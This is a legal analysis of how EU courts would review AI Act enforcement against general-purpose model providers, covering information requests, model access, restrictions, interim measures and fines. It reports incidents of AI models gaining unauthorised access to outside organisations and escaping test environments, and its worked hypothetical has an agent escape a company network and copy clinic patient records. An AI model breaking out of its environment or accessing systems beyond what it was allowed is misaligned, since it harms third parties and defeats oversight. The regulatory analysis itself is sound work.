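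Unlisted uses should therefore not count in favour of a particular restriction, because the provider would otherwise have to rebut a claim that nobody has made. Unlisted uses can still support light duties to monitor the model and report new uses, since these duties are meant to identify what is still unknown so that people can study it. As the use of Model M becomes clearer, the Commission can replace its rough judgment with a better one.

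A provider faces the same problem when it relies on unspecified benefits. It might say that blocking a capability would prevent some future medical discovery, but without a plausible account of who would make the discovery and how, this claim is no stronger than a warning about an unspecified catastrophe.

### How much risk may remain

A company can rarely reduce a risk to zero, so at some point it must be allowed to stop reducing it. For high-risk systems, Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that the remaining risk, called residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable". Article 55 has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models.

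British safety law handles this with the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Some risks are intolerable, and others are small enough to accept without special measures. For risks between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Costs may therefore exceed benefits somewhat, which is why Novelli and colleagues accept results above 1.

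The place of the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle in EU law is uncertain. The Commission sued the United Kingdom for limiting employers' safety duties to what was reasonably practicable (C-127/05). The Court of Justice took no position on ALARP itself. It dismissed the action in 2007 because, as Novelli and colleagues note, the Commission had not clearly identified the standard that the United Kingdom had failed to apply.

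Reasonableness still helps explain several parts of the AI Act. A provider of a high-risk system has to consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee and adopt measures that take account of the state of the art. The standard therefore becomes stricter as safeguards improve. If a new filter stops attacks that no earlier filter could stop, a provider can no longer call the risk from those attacks unavoidable.

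This approach is practical for Model M because it compares what one further safeguard adds with what it costs, so nobody has to know the total harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check on suspicious accounts costs €100,000 a year and stops most automated attacks in tests, while a second system costs €50 million and stops hardly any more. The first is clearly reasonable and the second is probably excessive, whether attackers would otherwise strike five hospitals or fifty.

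Weighing the burden against the harm works only when the risk is between negligible and intolerable. If the risk that remains after every reasonable safeguard is still intolerable, the model should not be on the market, regardless of the cost of the next safeguard or the state of the art. The Act does not set a threshold for intolerable risk from general-purpose models. Signatories of the Code of Practice set their own risk levels, so a company's choice may replace a political decision.

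### The benefits of using the model

Ebers objects that the AI Act accounts for the dangers of AI but not its benefits. People accept risks because they hope to gain something, so a law based only on harm provides no way to judge which risks are worth taking. In 2020, the European Parliament described the underuse of AI as a "major threat", citing economic stagnation and poorer opportunities for people.

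The EU's Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, allows a manufacturer to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Because some opaque AI systems are more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow, a manufacturer could argue that patients gain more from accuracy than they lose from opacity. Ebers thinks it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument, although the Act applies to many of the same devices.

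Gasiola and colleagues read the Act differently. They think it first weighs a system's potential harm against its purpose, and then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. Their best example is the ban on systems that infer emotions at work, which has an exception for medical and safety purposes. A system used for those purposes may interfere with workers' rights just as much, but the purpose justifies it. Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider a system's benefits before adding a use to the high-risk list.

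Gasiola and colleagues make the more convincing argument about AI systems, though the Act could state the point more clearly. Ebers's objection is stronger for general-purpose models. Neither the definition of systemic risk nor the criteria in Annex XIII mention benefits, and the first stage of weighing requires a purpose, which Model M does not have.

The proportionality test partly fills this gap. Since the fipronil case, the Commission has had to compare acting with not acting, and that comparison has to count the useful services that a restriction would remove. General claims that AI benefits or endangers society should carry little weight.

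The medical comparison also has limits. A hospital can test a scanner on the patients the manufacturer intends it for and measure how many tumours it finds, whereas Model M has no equivalent group. Its provider can show that the coding assistant saves time and the tutor improves marks, but the list of such benefits is as open-ended as the list of harms. It is better to compare the benefits that a particular restriction would remove with the harm it would prevent.

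### What precaution changes

The precautionary principle could enter the weight formula as a greater abstract weight for safety, or as a rule about proof. In Artegodan, the General Court described the principle as giving public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests, which supports the first reading. If security has an abstract weight of 2 and the provider's business freedom a weight of 1, the formula in the example becomes 2 / (4 × 2 × *R*). At the lowest reliability, the result is now 1, which is a tie, whereas the restriction would have failed without the greater weight for security.

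On the second reading, precaution only allows an uncertain harm to be counted. If a court ignored every harm that the authority had not proved, *R*₂ would be zero and the provider would always win. The formula already avoids this because it gives a doubtful harm less weight, provided that the evidence is better than the conjecture the General Court rejected in Pfizer. The authority does not have to remove the doubt before it acts.

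The second reading is more convincing as a general rule. An irreversible harm deserves a high grade for severity because of what it would do to people. Adding further weight because nobody knows whether the harm will happen would strengthen the authority's case as its evidence got worse. It would also conflict with the Epistemic Law of Balancing, which requires more certainty as the interference grows.

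The precedence of safety over economic interests can still help the Commission if the provider complains only about lost sales. It does not help if the measure restricts what users may write or exposes their conversations, because freedom of expression and privacy are not economic interests.

The Commission can also act on weak evidence by reducing the burden. Blocking one capability for three months while evaluators run a specific test may be a light interference, whereas a permanent block would be moderate. At a reliability of 1/4, the result for the temporary block is 1 / (4 × 1/4) = 1, so the burden and the harm are tied even with equal abstract weights. After three months, the Commission would need the test results to justify an extension.

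## Applying the test to information requests, access orders, restrictions and fines

A decision against one provider gives a court much more to examine than Article 55 does. By the time the Commission restricts Model M, it should know which version caused the problem, what tools the model had and how the provider responded. Uses that nobody has listed matter less, because the Commission has to justify only one measure against one danger.

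Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require measures up to a recall, and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three powers as designed to escalate. The Act does not always require that sequence, but a provider ordered to withdraw a model before the Commission had requested any information would have an obvious argument at the necessity step that a milder measure might have been enough.

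The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds procedural rules. Together with the Act, it limits each power to a different degree:

| Power | Limits in the text | Left to the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | "Necessary" for assessing compliance; "necessary and proportionate" if the scientific panel needs it | How many questions are too many |
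| Access to a model (Article 92) | "Appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Whether less access would be enough |
| Measures (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate"; mitigation also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | How much evidence a restriction or recall requires |
| Interim measures (Implementing Regulation) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Scope, duration and balancing |
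| Fines (Article 101) | Gravity and duration of the infringement; proportionality | The final amount |

### Information requests

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect answers. The stated purpose matters most for proportionality, because a court can't tell whether a document is necessary without knowing why the Commission wants it.

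In HeidelbergCement (C-247/14 P), decided in 2016, the Court of Justice annulled a Commission request for information because its reasons were too vague to show what infringement the Commission suspected. The Commission had sent the cement company a huge questionnaire in a cartel investigation, more than two years after the first inspections. The AI Office can ask broader questions at the start, when it is still finding out what a provider has, but by its fifth request about the same incident it should be able to say exactly what is missing.

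Requests for users' conversations need more care. In Meta Platforms Ireland (T-451/20), the General Court upheld a demand for internal Facebook documents containing certain search terms, but by then the Commission had agreed to examine sensitive personal documents in a separate virtual data room. The Office could use a similar arrangement for Model M, or ask for a sample without names.

### Access to the model

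An access decision must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. The Implementing Regulation allows access to the model's ordinary interface, its source code, its parameters and the servers it runs on. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. According to Recital 1, proportionality is one reason the Commission must specify these details in its decision.

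The requirement that access be "appropriate" resembles suitability more than necessity, but a court would still ask whether less access would be enough to answer the same question. If the Office wants to know whether Model M can take over a company network, its evaluators can probably find out through the interface, with the refusals switched off. They have a stronger case for access to the parameters if they want to know how easily a thief could remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Even then, they could work on the provider's servers to avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen.

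The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because a provider that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. But if the parameters leaked during the evaluation, the provider would have no record of who had taken them. A sealed log that neither side could open unless there had been a security breach would protect both interests, and the Office should give reasons if it refuses one.

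### The gap in Article 93

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Only a request to mitigate requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

The wording lets the Commission recall an entire model without an evaluation, while a provider asked only to add a filter can insist on one first, which is the wrong way round. The Commission might defend the difference by pointing to emergencies or to providers that refuse access. These are good reasons for a temporary restriction but not for a permanent recall. A court would probably use the proportionality test to require at least as much evidence for a recall as for a filter.

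The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. The Commission can refuse them, but the offer still gives a court a specific, less restrictive alternative to examine. A provider therefore has good reason to make its offer in writing and attach test results.

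Recital 169 provides for judicial review of all decisions under the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*). Article 93 refers to "requests", so the Commission might argue that there is no decision to challenge. But a provider that ignores a request for measures risks a fine, so judges would probably treat the request as a binding act.

### Interim measures and the right to be heard

Under Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight (a prima facie finding). The article sets no maximum duration and mentions neither proportionality nor a hearing. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar power over online platforms, but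 only for a specified period that it can renew where necessary. A court would probably expect interim measures on AI models to have an end date too.

A provider could first challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. The Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation under two articles of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings to impose fines. Neither article clearly authorises a new kind of market ban, and an implementing act may not add essential rules to the law it implements. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, so the regulation only settles the procedure. That answer is plausible, but interim measures would then also have to meet Article 93's condition that they be "necessary and appropriate".

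The right to be heard is better protected in fine proceedings. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention. Normally, only its outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the file unredacted, and even they cannot see internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel.

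For measures other than fines, Article 94 of the Act applies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to comment. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Withdrawing a model can cost more than a fine, so it is odd that the provider gets less time to respond than it would for a fine, and no detailed rules on access to the file. It could still request access under Article 41 of the Charter.

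### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If Model M's provider has a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Article 101 has no lower maximum for small companies, so the Commission would have to allow for size when it sets the amount.

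The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the fine, it must take into account the provider's commitments, including those under a code of practice. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it without first finding a manifest error.

Fines for refusing access or giving false information are the safest, because the Commission does not have to estimate how dangerous the model is. A fine for insufficient mitigation under Article 55 is much riskier, because a provider that used reasonable safeguards and had no warning that they were too weak could credibly deny negligence.

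### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office titled the requests "Simple request for information", which could mislead a competition lawyer, because companies in competition cases can leave a simple request unanswered without being fined. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, however, providers can be fined for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

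Two incidents from the summer soon dominated the Office's work: the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that both companies had volunteered documents and that the Office sent its requests after finding those documents insufficient. The Commission tried voluntary cooperation first, which should help it at the necessity step. The questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the use of models is monitored. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

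Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission does not have to show that the Act applies before requesting information, because it may need that information to find out. It would have to show that the Act applies before imposing a fine for breaching Article 55.

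Withdrawing a model from the market could also fail the suitability test. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Taking a company's public model off the European market would do little to stop a different, internal model from escaping a test in California. Binding commitments on how the company isolates its tests would address that danger much better.

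Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to the headline *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In California, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the suit was brought under the state's computer crime law and will not settle what the AI Act allows. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

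The Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. In the Amazon case, the General Court accepted that saving Commission staff time can justify a general rule. Saving staff time would be a much weaker justification for a harsh decision against a single company, because the Office is supposed to examine that company's circumstances.

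Critics disagree about whether the Commission is doing too little or too much. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had stayed silent after the Hugging Face break-in. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wanted the Office to use its powers early and focus on the few providers with the most capable models. President Trump, angry about an €890 million fine on Google under another EU law, accused the Union of "robbing" American companies.

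Touzet's advice is compatible with proportionality, because early requests for information are light measures and the Commission has the most reason to send them to providers of the most capable models. The Commission could not cite political pressure as a reason in a decision, and it should not fine OpenAI to look firm or spare Anthropic to avoid a trade dispute.

### A restriction on Model M

Suppose that in spring 2027 a Portuguese software company gives a faulty program to an AI agent, a version of Model M that works on its own with tools. The agent has no data for testing its repair. It finds a flaw in the company's network, gets onto the internet and copies patient records from a clinic's booking system. The provider reports the incident. The Office asks for the logs and then evaluates Model M on 200 simulated repair jobs with missing data. The model breaks into an outside system in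 40 of them. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The Commission restricts Model M for four months. Customers in the Union may use it as an agent only if a person approves each new connection to an outside system. The tutor and the hiring tool work as before. The coding assistant still works, but customers can no longer leave it running overnight.

To show suitability, the Commission should state its aim of protecting outside computer systems from agents. It can cite the logs as evidence of what happened at the clinic, and the simulated jobs as evidence of the risk that it will happen again. If an older, weaker model failed to break in, that would help show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires. The Commission also needs evidence that having a person approve connections reduces break-ins. If evaluators repeat the 200 jobs with this approval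 in place and count only one break-in, the evidence is convincing.

The provider should object that the restriction is inconsistent. If rival models behave just as badly and stay on sale unrestricted, customers will switch to them and the clinics will be no safer. The Commission may start with the model that caused the incident, but it should be able to show that it is testing the others. If the Commission already had equally bad results for two rivals and had done nothing, the objection would probably succeed.

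At the necessity step, the Commission must compare approval with milder options, such as a warning to customers or automatic monitoring by the provider. Suppose the provider offers monitoring as a binding commitment, and 12 break-ins still occur in the same 200 jobs. Monitoring is then less effective than approval, under which one occurs. The Commission should also state what test result would end the restriction, so that the provider can improve its system and ask for another test.

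The provider's objection to the measure's scope is stronger. Some customers use the coding assistant to test their own websites, and the restriction requires a person to approve those connections too. Exempting systems whose owners have agreed to testing would protect outsiders just as well. Unless the Commission can explain why it could not verify that agreement, this part of the restriction is unnecessary.

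Balancing is the hardest step for the Commission. The provider expects to lose €6 million in sales and points out that European customers ran eight million unattended jobs in the previous four months, with one known break-in. Based on that record, the restriction would prevent about one break-in, or five or six on a cautious estimate. The simulated jobs don't disprove this estimate, because the evaluators chose situations in which the model had a reason to break in.

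The Commission could reply that the next victim might be a hospital's emergency department. An even stronger reply would be an estimate of how many break-ins had gone unnoticed. If a random sample of 100,000 job logs contained three, the estimated total for eight million jobs would be about 240, and the restriction would be easy to defend. If the Commission neither checked for unnoticed break-ins nor gave an estimate, it would risk repeating its mistake in BASF Agro.

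A court would ask for these documents:

- the incident logs, with the model's version, tools and safeguards;
- the information requests and the provider's replies;
- the evaluation plan and all the results, including those that favour the provider;
- the evaluators' declarations of interest, since the Commission has to check outside experts' links to providers over at least the previous 12 months;
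- the tests of the approval step and of the monitoring system;
- the estimates of what would happen with and without the restriction, including the effects on customers;
- the provider's comments and the Commission's answers to them.

The Commission should put its scientific reasoning in the decision itself, because the provider may never see the internal papers.

Suing would not suspend the restriction, so the provider would have to ask the President of the General Court for a suspension and show urgency. Lost sales rarely suffice unless they threaten the company's survival. The four months would therefore probably end before the judgment, just as Gowan's approval expired before the judgment in its case. A prompt hearing and a clear condition for lifting the restriction may help the provider more than a later victory in court.

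### Signs of a decision likely to be annulled

Under the usual lenient review of technical decisions, one doubtful judgment will seldom be enough to annul a measure. These faults are more serious:

- The Commission relies on tests of another version of the model, or of one without the safeguards that customers have, and does not explain why the results still apply.
- The reasons would fit any provider, because they describe what advanced models might do and not what this one did.
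- The provider offered a specific commitment, with test results, and the Commission rejected it in a sentence.
- The Commission recalls a model without evaluating it, although it had time and the provider had offered access.
- An urgent measure has no end date, or the Commission never hears the provider after imposing it.
- The restriction covers every use of the model when the evidence concerns one.
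- The Commission fines a provider for weak safeguards but cannot say what a careful provider would have done differently.
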